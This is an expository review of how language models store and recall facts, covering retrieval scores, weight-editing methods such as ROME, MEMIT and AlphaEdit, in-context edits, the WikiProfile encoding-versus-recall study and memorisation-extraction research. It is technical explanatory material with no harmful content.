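# How strongly language models hold facts, and how easily those facts can be changed

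## How a language model stores, recalls and is made to change a fact

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that stay fixed while people use the model. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts a very large body of text well. A model that predicts text about France well will tend to put a high probability on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", even though nobody entered that fact into the weights individually.

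Researchers have asked how reliably a prompt can bring out facts held in this way, and whether someone can change one of them without retraining the whole model. Together these raise the harder question of whether a fact the model recalls easily resists change more or less than one it barely recalls. Answering it requires measuring how strongly the model holds a fact and how completely an edit replaces it. There is no standard way to measure either, and the choice of measure can change the answer.

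### Facts and prompts

Most work in the field splits a statement into a subject, a relation and an object, written (s, r, o), as in (France, capital, Paris). This form leaves out much, including dates and degrees of certainty, but it gives researchers something they can count and alter. It describes the fact, not how the weights hold it. To test whether a model recalls the fact, researchers have to turn the subject and relation back into text, usually with a template for each relation (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *MQUAKE*). For the relation "head of government" and the subject "United Kingdom", the template gives "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is", and the model has recalled the fact if its continuation matches the object.

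*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced LAMA, an early and influential test of this kind. LAMA turned facts into fill-in-the-blank statements and scored each model by how highly it ranked the right word against every other word in a fixed vocabulary. The working assumption was that a model that ranks the right words higher holds more facts. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) notes that a score from one wording gives only a lower bound on what the model holds, because a relation can usually be worded in more than one way and the model may succeed on a wording that nobody tried. A model can therefore encode a fact (hold it in its weights) without recalling it (producing it when asked).

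The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork make a related distinction in human memory between storage strength, which is how thoroughly a person has learned something, and retrieval strength, which is how easily the person can recall it at a given moment. Someone may have learned a childhood phone number thoroughly and still fail to recall it. The distinction is a useful analogy for language models, but the evidence for it comes from people and does not show how a model's weights store facts.

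### Four ways to score retrieval strength

For a language model, retrieval strength means how likely the model is to recall a fact across different prompts and repeated samples. The simplest measure is accuracy on one prompt, which marks the model's most probable answer right or wrong. This measure is coarse because an answer with probability 0.51 gets the same mark as one with probability 0.99. Quirks of the prompt can also affect the score.

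A researcher can instead draw many answers and count the share that are correct. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) uses this idea in a scheme called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). For each question, SliCK estimates $P_{\text{Correct}}$, the chance that the model gives the right answer, from ten random prompts, each with four worked examples before the question. A fact is Unknown if the model never produces the right answer and Known if it does so at least once. The scheme also grades Known facts by how well the model knows them. In a later application, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a fact is HighlyKnown if the model's top answer is right under every prompt configuration. It is WeaklyKnown if the top answer is wrong under all 20 prompt variations, but baseline accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts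 was still about 0.15 to 0.17. A test that checked only the top answers under those prompts would have counted these facts as ones the model lacks.

Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can read the probability of the object directly instead of sampling answers. If the object has several tokens, its probability is the product of theirs, which penalises long names. Perplexity corrects for length. It is $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token given those before it. A value of 1 means certainty, and higher values mean the model assigned lower probabilities to the answer's tokens. Both scores count only one wording of the answer, so a model that puts half its probability on "Paris" and most of the rest on "the city of Paris" would wrongly appear unsure.

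The last kind of score, consistency, measures whether the answer stays the same when the wording of the question changes. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote 328 paraphrases for 38 relations and found poor consistency in every model they tried, with large differences between relations. Those models are now old, so their results are weak evidence of how consistent current systems are, but the measure is still used. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) applied it only to relations that allow a single correct object and let the model choose only from a fixed list of candidates. These restrictions make answers simpler to score, but they also make the task easier than open questioning. A model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, for example if it answers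 "Lyon" to every wording of the question about France's capital.

These scores can rank the same two facts differently. Suppose a researcher tests facts A and B on four prompts each. The model gives the right answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20 for A, and 0.65 on all four prompts for B.

| Score (invented example) | Fact A | Fact B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Best prompt | 0.95 | 0.65 |
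| Worst prompt | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Geometric mean of the four probabilities | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Chance that one sample from each prompt gives four right answers | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The means are almost equal. A has the better best case and B the better worst case, and a study that used only A's first prompt would rate A as much the stronger fact. Averaging logarithms, as a perplexity score does, favours B because a single bad prompt lowers the average sharply. None of these scores is wrong. The best prompt is more relevant to whether the weights contain the fact at all, and the worst is more relevant to someone who has to rely on the model's answers. But sorting facts into "strong" and "weak" before trying to edit them requires choosing a score, so two experiments that choose differently may label different facts "strong".

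### Changing the weights

An edit is a targeted change that makes the model give a new object for a fact while leaving other facts alone. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) writes an edit as (s, r, o → o\*), where o\* is the new object. Early methods were designed to make modest changes. For example, *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) changes a question-answering model's answer for the capital of Namibia from "Namibia" to "Windhoek".

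The obvious way to change a fact is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on the new statement. The procedure repeatedly adjusts each weight it may alter by a small amount, in the direction that raises the probability of the new object. The basic procedure doesn't specify which other predictions should stay the same. Wang and colleagues list the two standard complaints, that fine-tuning can take a lot of computation and that unconstrained changes to the weights put existing knowledge at risk.

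Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, fine-tuned a single layer of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on one false statement at a time. The new object became more probable than the old one on 100% of the prompts used for the edits and on 87.9% of rephrased prompts. The edits also damaged facts about neighbouring subjects, for which the old object is still correct. For example, if an edit moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, other Seattle landmarks are neighbours. The correct object was more probable than the new one in only 40.4% of these neighbouring cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Capping the size of each weight change raised this figure to 70.3% but reduced success on rephrased prompts to 48.7%.

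De Cao and colleagues had tried to avoid this trade-off by training a second neural network to edit the first model. This network takes a desired change as input and outputs a shift in the first model's weights. They trained it under a constraint that the first model's other predictions should barely change.

#### ROME and the key-value view

Meng and colleagues instead calculated the change directly, using ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the first of the locate-then-edit methods used in most experiments on editability. Understanding ROME requires a little background on how language models are built.

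A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which processes each position separately. The MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple non-linear function, turns the current state at a position into a vector $k$. The second, $W$, multiplies $k$ to give $v = Wk$, which the layer adds to that state. On the key-value view, $k$ is a key that represents the subject, and $v$ is a value that contains what the layer contributes about it. When the model reaches the last token of "Space Needle", the key represents the landmark and the value might encode its city, Seattle.

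Meng and colleagues arrived at the middle layers by damaging the model's representation of the subject and then restoring one internal state at a time, to see which restorations helped to bring the right answer back. The middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token stood out. (Whether finding a fact's location helps anyone to edit it is a separate matter, which *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) takes up.)

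ROME then changes $W$ in one chosen layer. It looks for the new matrix $\hat W$ that disturbs the stored keys and values as little as possible, in the least-squares sense, while sending the subject's key exactly to a new value. The solution is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Here $k_*$ is the subject's key, $v_*$ is the value that would make the model give the new object, and $Wk_*$ is the value the layer produces now. The columns of $K$ are the keys already in use, and the matrix $C = KK^{\top}$ summarises them. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. The superscript $\top$ turns columns into rows.

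To compute the key $k_*$, the method places each of 50 short random texts before the subject, runs them through the model, and averages the resulting keys. To compute the value $v_*$, it uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model predict the new object when substituted for the layer's output at the subject's last token. A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the edit changes the landmark's location but not what kind of thing the model treats it as.

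Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, so the edit also changes the output for subjects whose keys overlap with the edited one. The factor $C^{-1}$ is meant to steer the change away from directions that many keys share.

ROME's formula has no term for how well known the fact is. The old object enters only through $Wk_*$, which the method subtracts. So if a strongly held fact does resist a ROME edit, the resistance might come from $v_*$, which may need to be larger to outweigh a confident answer, or from the layers that ROME doesn't edit, which may still contribute the old answer.

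On GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new object more likely than the original one on 100% of direct prompts and 96.4% of rephrased ones. For neighbouring subjects, the correct object remained more likely than the new one in 75.4% of cases, close to the unedited model's 78.1%. ROME was not meant as a practical tool. It edits one fact at a time and in only one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

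#### MEMIT

The same group soon extended the method to thousands of facts. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, adds to the old matrix $W_0$ the change

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0K_1.$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of all the facts to edit and the columns of $M_1$ are the values wanted for them, so $R$ is the gap between what the layer should produce and what it produces now. $C_0$ stands in for the keys of everything the layer already stores. It is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over a sample of inputs, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets how much the old associations weigh against the new; 15,000 is a typical value. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME imposes the new fact as an equality, while MEMIT relaxes it to a least-squares target, which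 makes a formula for whole batches possible. As a result, a single layer in MEMIT may not reach the wanted value exactly, and it tends to fall further short when $\lambda$ is larger.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8, starting from the lowest. At each layer, it makes a fraction of the change still needed, dividing that change by the number of layers left to edit. It then recomputes the model's internal states, because changing one layer affects all the layers above it. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the new answer ranked first on 96.7% of direct prompts with MEMIT, compared with 21.0% with ROME applied one fact at a time and 26.4% for the unedited model.

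A long sequence of edits, however, can affect a model differently from a single batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) made edits to GPT-J one at a time from a set of 2,000 and found that the score on neighbouring facts declined continuously under both ROME and MEMIT. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did.

#### AlphaEdit

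Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, went after this erosion by restricting where a change may go. Suppose the columns of $K_0$ are the keys of facts that the editor wants to protect. If a change to the weights gives zero when it multiplies every one of those keys, the layer's output for them can't move. The changes with this property lie in what mathematicians call the (left) null space of $K_0$, and AlphaEdit uses a projection matrix $P$ to force the change into it, so that $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$. The change it applies is

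$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R\,K_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I)^{-1},$$

where $R$ and $K_1$ have the same meaning as in MEMIT, $K_p$ holds the keys of facts edited in earlier rounds, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which comes from a penalty on large changes. MEMIT balances new facts against old ones. AlphaEdit drops that balance and lets the projection do the protecting.

The guarantee is mathematically exact but holds only approximately in practice. Fang and colleagues estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia triples, so the guarantee covers only what that sample represents. The relevant eigenvalues, which measure how much the protected keys use each direction, are rarely exactly zero, so they treat every direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 or less as free to change. After 2,000 sequential edits to Meta's Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on direct prompts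 and 94.2% on rephrased ones, while MEMIT had fallen to 65.7% and 64.7%. The score on neighbours still dropped from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. Even AlphaEdit's drop of more than 20 points is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "other knowledge stays unchanged".

In an independent check, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) closely reproduced the editing scores on the original three models. Performance was stable up to 3,000 sequential edits but worse after about 5,000, and the method's advantage carried over unevenly to newer model families. On Llama 3.2 1B, for instance, direct-prompt success was 91.7%, but the score on neighbours fell from 85.1% to 60.0%. Large numbers of edits also reduced the models' general competence and weakened their refusals of unsafe requests.

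### Edits that leave the weights alone

Some editors change a model's answers without changing the model itself. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes SERAC, which adds three parts to the original model: a store of edits in plain text, a classifier that estimates whether a question falls within the scope of any stored edit, and a small second model that answers using an edit. The classifier scores each new question against every stored edit. If the highest score is at least 0.5, the second model answers, with that edit included in its input. Otherwise the original model answers. Suppose the store holds "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". A good classifier should also send "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?" to the second model, since the edit affects that answer too. If the classifier scores such a question too low, the original model answers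 it using the old fact.

In-context edits are simpler still. The editor states the new fact in the prompt. In *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), the editor puts an editing prompt before the query, and the edit succeeds if the model gives the new object instead of the old one. The editing prompt can be a single sentence, such as the prefix "Imagine that ... would have been ..." used by a baseline in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024). More elaborate versions, such as the one in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), use a retriever to add worked demonstrations to the prompt.

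SERAC and in-context edits leave the original fact unchanged in the model's weights. An in-context edit therefore tests whether a sentence in the prompt can outweigh what the weights supply, while a ROME edit tests whether altered weights in one layer can outweigh the rest of the network. The same fact may well be easy to change by one method and hard to change by the other. How easily a fact can be changed always depends on both the editing method and the test.

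### What counts as a successful edit

Three measures recur in nearly every study, under a confusing variety of names.

| Measure | What it counts | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-prompt success | Edits that give the new answer on the exact prompt used for the edit | Efficacy, reliability, success rate |
| Rephrased-prompt success | Edits that give the new answer when the same question is worded differently | Generalization, generality, paraphrase score, equivalence accuracy |
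| Unrelated facts unchanged | Facts outside the edit whose answers survive it | Specificity, locality, neighbourhood score, retain accuracy |

The names obscure real differences, most of which come from the two standard test sets. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact for the ROME paper. It has 21,919 records, each pairing a true fact with a false replacement, along with two rephrased prompts and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects. They chose false replacements because edits in earlier benchmarks often inserted answers that were already likely under the model. The other set, zsRE, is older and comes from question answering. For ROME they used 10,000 of its records, each with a real fact, one paraphrase and one unrelated fact.

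The sets also define success differently. On zsRE, the new answer must be the model's top answer. On CounterFact, the new object only needs a higher probability than the old one, so an edit can pass even if the model will almost never give the new answer. This would happen if an edit cut the old object's probability from 0.90 to 0.02 and raised the new one's to 0.03, while a third answer had 0.60. Pass rates in real tests can hide a similar problem. In the GPT-2 XL tests, MEND, another editor that works through a second trained network, made the new object more probable than the old one on 65.4% of rephrased prompts, but the average gap between the two probabilities was only 12.2 percentage points. Even ROME's gap shrank from 97.9 points on direct prompts to 62.7 on rephrased ones, while its pass rate barely changed.

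A high or unchanged "specificity" score also means little unless one knows which test of unrelated facts produced it. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing* defines specificity as output identical to the unedited model's, so an unedited model would pass every time. CounterFact tests whether the model still gives the true object a higher probability than the new one for neighbouring subjects, and the unedited GPT-2 XL scores 78.1%. zsRE measures accuracy on an unrelated fact. The unedited model scores 24.2%, and the score after editing is 24.2% with ROME and 24.1% with MEND. Meng and colleagues call this an insensitive measure of damage, because harm tends to fall on closely related subjects and zsRE draws its unrelated facts from all kinds of subjects.

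Some damage does not show up in any of the three measures. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore add general reasoning benchmarks in *Diagnosing Model Editing via Knowledge Spectrum*, and Zhong and colleagues wrote MQuAKE to test whether the consequences of an edited fact change too.

Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one on 22.2% of CounterFact's records, and GPT-J did so on 16.3%. Fang and colleagues report 7.9% for Llama 3 8B. On these records, the edit did not have to overcome a firmly recalled fact, at least on the prompt tested. They still count towards direct-prompt success like any other record, so an average over the whole set mixes facts that the model held strongly with facts that it may hardly have held at all.

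## Facts that are stored but not reliably recalled

A model can answer a question wrongly because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but failed to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which covers 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families. They concluded that the strongest of these models store nearly all the facts in the benchmark, and that most of their remaining errors are failures of recall.

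### The WikiProfile test

The benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and ten questions about each fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, and an automated check using web search removed facts whose questions had more than one answer. One fact is about Love and Money, a Scottish band that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of the band Friends Again.

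Two of the ten questions test encoding. Both start with the original Wikipedia text up to just before the answer. For the band Love and Money, this passage gives the city, the founding year and the names of the other three members, and stops just before the name of the bassist, Paterson. The model completes the sentence in one task and answers a question about the bassist's name in the other. The second task is included because chat models don't always continue a text as expected.

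Another four questions test knowledge without providing the passage. Two ask for the bassist, one in wording close to the article's and one in everyday language. The other two reverse the question, giving Paterson's name and asking for the band. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answers every question eight times, and a second model grades the answers. If $c_q$ answers to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the question's score is $g(q) = c_q/(c_q+i_q)$, which leaves out answers that are too vague to grade. Write $E_f$ for the two encoding tasks for a fact $f$ and $Q_f$ for the four knowledge questions. Then

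$$\text{the model encodes } f \text{ if } \exists q \in E_f:\ g(q) > 0.5, \qquad \text{the model knows } f \text{ if } \forall q \in Q_f:\ g(q) > 0.5.$$

A fact counts as encoded only if the model passes at least one of two tasks, and as known only if it passes all four questions. When eight answers can be graded, at least five must be correct to pass.

Calderon and colleagues also vary whether the model may think, meaning write out intermediate text before answering. They test knowledge both with and without thinking, but they never allow it in the encoding tasks, since a model might then work out a fact it has not stored. They use the results to assign each fact to one of five profiles.

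| Profile | What the model does with the Love and Money fact |
|---|---|
| Direct recall | Supplies Paterson's name after the passage and passes all four questions without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Supplies the name after the passage but passes all four questions only when it thinks first |
| Recall failure | Supplies the name after the passage but fails at least one of the four questions even with thinking |
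| Encoding failure | Fails both tasks with the passage, and fails at least one of the four questions with or without thinking |
| Inference without encoding | Fails both tasks with the passage but passes all four questions when it thinks |

A recall failure can be quite mild. Under this rule, a model does not know the fact if it always names Paterson when asked for the bassist but names the band in only four of eight answers to one reversed question.

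### What the models stored and what they recalled

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Direct recall as a share of encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 47% |
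| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 6% |

The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts in the benchmark. According to the paper's summary, 25–33% of all the facts were ones these models encoded but could not reliably recall without thinking. GPT-5 without thinking failed to reliably recall about 38% of all the facts, including those it had not encoded.

Calderon and colleagues conclude from the Gemma models that making a model larger increases what it stores without necessarily improving what it can access. Encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the 1B model to 23% in the 27B model, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But only encoded facts can count as recall failures, so a model that encodes more facts has more facts it can fail to recall. The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing direct recall by encoding. By that measure, the 27B model was also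 much better at recall, though it still recalled fewer than half of the facts it encoded.

Failures were more common for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. The recall gap was the larger one in ten of the 13 models, the exceptions being the three smallest Gemma models. (Page views are only a proxy for how often a fact appeared in training, which is a better-studied predictor of recall.)

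A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B and asks for A, a finding Berglund and colleagues named the "reversal curse". In WikiProfile, every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reversed questions for 74%. Looking only at encoded facts might favour the direct questions, because they share the same answer as the encoding tasks, but the gap remained when the comparison covered all facts. It also remained when the comparison was made separately for people, places and other types of answer.

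### How much of the gap comes from the scoring rule

Passing at least one of two questions is much easier than passing four out of four, and this difference alone creates a gap between the share of facts a model is said to encode and the share it is said to know. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of passing any question about a fact, with or without the passage, and that the questions are independent. It passes at least one of two with probability $1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99$ and all four with probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. A study would report that this model encodes 99% of facts and knows 66%, even though the passage makes no difference to its performance. Those figures are close to the real ones for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.

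The rule can also exaggerate the difference between popular and rare facts. In the next hypothetical example, the model does slightly better on every question about popular facts, and this advantage is not specific to recall.

| Invented example | Chance of passing any one question | At least one of two | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular facts | 0.96 | 0.998 | 0.85 |
| Rare facts | 0.89 | 0.988 | 0.63 |

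A 7-point difference on single questions shrinks to 1 point under the encoding rule and grows to 22 under the knowledge rule. For Gemini 3 Pro, the measured gap between popular and rare facts was 21 points in recall and 5 points in encoding. However, the model failed to encode 5.5% of rare facts and 0.5% of popular ones, so its encoding failure rate was eleven times as high for rare facts. Its failure rate on direct recall was only about 2.4 times as high. Rare facts therefore fare worse mainly in recall if one subtracts percentages, but mainly in encoding if one compares failure rates.

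This objection is weakened by the fact that a model's answers to different questions about the same fact are correlated. A model that can name the bassist when asked one way can usually do so when asked another way. If passing one question always meant passing the rest, the two rules would give the same share and the artefact would disappear. The correlation is presumably only partial, but the published profiles don't show how strong it is.

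Calderon and colleagues also tried different thresholds. Even at 0.99, where a pass needs every gradable answer to be correct, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. Lucky answers are unlikely to explain this. Recall failures became more common at stricter thresholds, but an all-four rule would produce this anyway. When they regraded 4,160 answers with GPT-5 instead of Gemini, the two graders agreed on 98.2%. Resampling suggested that eight answers per question were enough to estimate the share of facts passed to within about half a percentage point.

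There was also no significant difference between the formal and everyday wordings in 104 statistical tests. This means neither wording was harder overall, but the same facts may not have passed under both. For example, 80% of facts could pass under each wording, but not the same 80%, and an all-four rule would reject every fact that passed under only one.

Comparisons that apply the same scoring rule to both sides are more reliable. A model has to pass both questions in a pair, whether the pair is direct or reversed, so the scoring rule alone can't explain why the reversed pairs did worse. The comparison with and without thinking is similarly fair because both conditions use the same four questions. A cleaner measure of the overall gap would compare scores on the direct question alone, with and without the passage.

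### Whether the passage gives the answer away

Even that comparison would not settle whether a model had stored the fact, because the model might infer it from a passage of about a hundred words. Someone who had never read about Love and Money, but knew the Glasgow music scene of the 1980s, could make a decent guess at the bassist from the other members' names.

The selection rules were meant to prevent this by having Gemini choose only answers that it judged non-trivial and impossible to guess from the preceding text. The instructions give the airline Airlink as a bad case, because a reader told that it is based in Johannesburg can fill in South Africa. The ban on thinking also blocks inference that a model would have to write out, though not inference that happens inside a single pass through the network. The smallest Gemma model failed to encode 85% of the facts, so competence in English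 can't be enough to guess most answers from the passages. A much stronger model may still guess much better. The paper's robustness checks don't include the most direct test, which would be to run the two encoding tasks on pages about events after a model's training ended, where a correct answer could only come from inference.

The multiple-choice results offer some further support. When given four options, nine models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the weights connect the two entities in both directions, and that the models fail only at producing the answer.

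A model can sometimes recognise the right answer without having stored the connection, though, by ruling out other options. The options for the reversed Love and Money question are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question mentions former members of Friends Again, which all but rules out that option. A model that guesses at random among four options has about a 3% chance of getting at least five of eight answers right. If it can rule out two options each time and guesses between the others, the chance is 36%. So the multiple-choice scores are good evidence that the models have some information about reversed facts, but weaker evidence that they hold those facts as firmly in reverse as in the original direction.

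### Recall through thinking

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but did not reliably recall without thinking, even though the questions need only one fact and seem to require no reasoning. Thinking helped more where direct recall was weaker. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the difference between them from 9 points to 2.

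In most of the models trained to think, thinking raised both the chance of at least one correct answer in eight and the chance of being correct nearly every time. If thinking only made answers more varied, it should raise the first by luck but not the second. The Gemma models, however, think only because a prompt tells them to reason step by step. In the three larger ones, thinking made an occasional correct answer more likely and consistent correctness less likely, as extra variety would.

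Calderon and colleagues report that thinking recovered only 5–20% of the facts that models had not encoded. They infer that thinking mostly helps a model reach an answer it already stores, rather than work out the answer from other facts. That seems the likelier explanation, but the result doesn't rule out the other, because a model that encodes one fact about a band probably encodes others about it and so has more to infer from.

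Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning let models answer one-step questions that they could practically never answer without it. However, when a model invented an intermediate fact while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. Favouring reasoning without invented facts improved accuracy.

How many facts a model recovers by thinking also depends on how well it thinks. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of general-knowledge questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. It concludes that the models do not reason as well as they could by default when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning. A fact now classed as a recall failure might therefore move to another profile after a prompt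 change or further training, without any new fact being added to the weights.

### Sampling the same question many times

A simpler way to bring out a weakly held fact is to ask again. If one sampled answer is correct with probability $q$, then $n$ independent samples contain at least one correct answer with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If each sample has a probability $q = 0.01$ of being correct, at least one of eight samples is correct about 8% of the time, and at least one of 100 is correct about 63% of the time. We can safely treat the samples as independent because each is a fresh draw from the same model with the same prompt, but that assumption isn't safe for the four WikiProfile questions.

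The method comes from research on memorised text, where researchers worry that a model may reproduce private or copyrighted passages from its training data. The usual test gives the model the start of a passage, takes the most probable token at every step (greedy sampling), and checks whether the output matches the original exactly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this test can miss a memorised passage. In one example, the model's most probable token matched the original for 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so the greedy output diverged from the original and did not return to it. Random sampling produced the whole 50-token continuation with probability 16.2%, or about once in six attempts.

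The greedy test extracted 1.3% of 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in the models' training data, from a model with 2.8 billion weights, while repeated sampling could extract 9.04%. For a model with 12 billion weights, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The choice of test also changed which of two similar models, Pythia 1B and GPT-Neo 1.3B, appeared to have memorised more.

Given enough attempts, a model might produce the right words by chance, so Hayes and colleagues ran the same procedure on emails from outside the training data. With 500,000 samples per email, they could expect with 90% confidence to extract 4.4% of the training emails and 0.3% of the unseen ones. A short factual answer is much easier to produce by chance than a 50-token passage. If a question asks for a month and the model picks one at random, eight samples will include the right month about half the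 time, and 100 samples almost always will. Being correct at least once is therefore good evidence that a model has memorised a long passage, but it can be very poor evidence that the model has stored a fact. SliCK's Known category requires only one correct answer, so it has the same weakness on easily guessed questions.

#### Repetition in training

Hayes and colleagues found that phone numbers were easier to extract the more often they appeared in the training data, under both greedy and repeated sampling. They prompted the model with the text that came before each phone number. The advantage of repeated sampling over greedy sampling also grew with repetition, so the greedy test misses the most when the text is repeated most often.

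Something similar probably explains the large differences between books that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books. Starting at every tenth character of each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. That threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gives every token a probability of 0.9 reproduces 50 in a row only about 0.5% of the time.

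On average, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages from the collection that the books came from, but the amount varied widely between books. Passages with at least a 1% chance of exact reproduction covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. The model had also memorised effectively all of Orwell's *1984*. Cooper and colleagues suspected in advance that models would memorise more of popular books because other sources duplicate their text, but they did not vary the number of copies, so the results for these books alone can't prove it. Results from a control model, Phi 4, also support this explanation. Its training data did not include whole copyrighted books, and it could reproduce only a few pieces of one such book, all of them widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible.

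Longer prompts brought out more text, just as the WikiProfile passages bring out more facts. But some passages of the books could not be extracted even when the prompt contained the 800 tokens before them. For novels published after training ended, which provide a kind of control that WikiProfile lacks, the probabilities were negligible except for copyright notices and popular quotations.

#### Reciting a text and knowing a fact

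A model can recite a passage without being able to answer questions about the facts in it. For example, it might continue the Wikipedia sentence about Love and Money word for word but fail to name the band that Bobby Paterson helped to form. It might also correctly identify Paris as the capital of France without having memorised any particular sentence that states this. Extraction rates therefore measure how firmly a model holds a sequence of words, and an exact-match test marks a correct paraphrase as a failure.

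WikiProfile's encoding tasks fall between the two. They supply the original wording, as an extraction test does, but accept any correct form of the answer. A pass shows that the model can produce the fact after the text in which it probably learned it. It doesn't show whether other question formats draw on the same weights.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for stored facts without relying on the model to produce them. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the correct answer higher.

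The method can use the model's output, such as the probability of generating an answer or the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is right. It can also use the model's internal states. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe, a linear classifier that estimates whether a candidate answer is correct from the model's internal state after it has processed the question and the answer. If the probe ranks answers better than every output-based method, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

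Researchers tested three open models with seven to nine billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model and added the correct answer by hand if it was missing. A probe that read the models' internal activations beat the best output-based method for every model and every type of question. Its score was 40% higher on average, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

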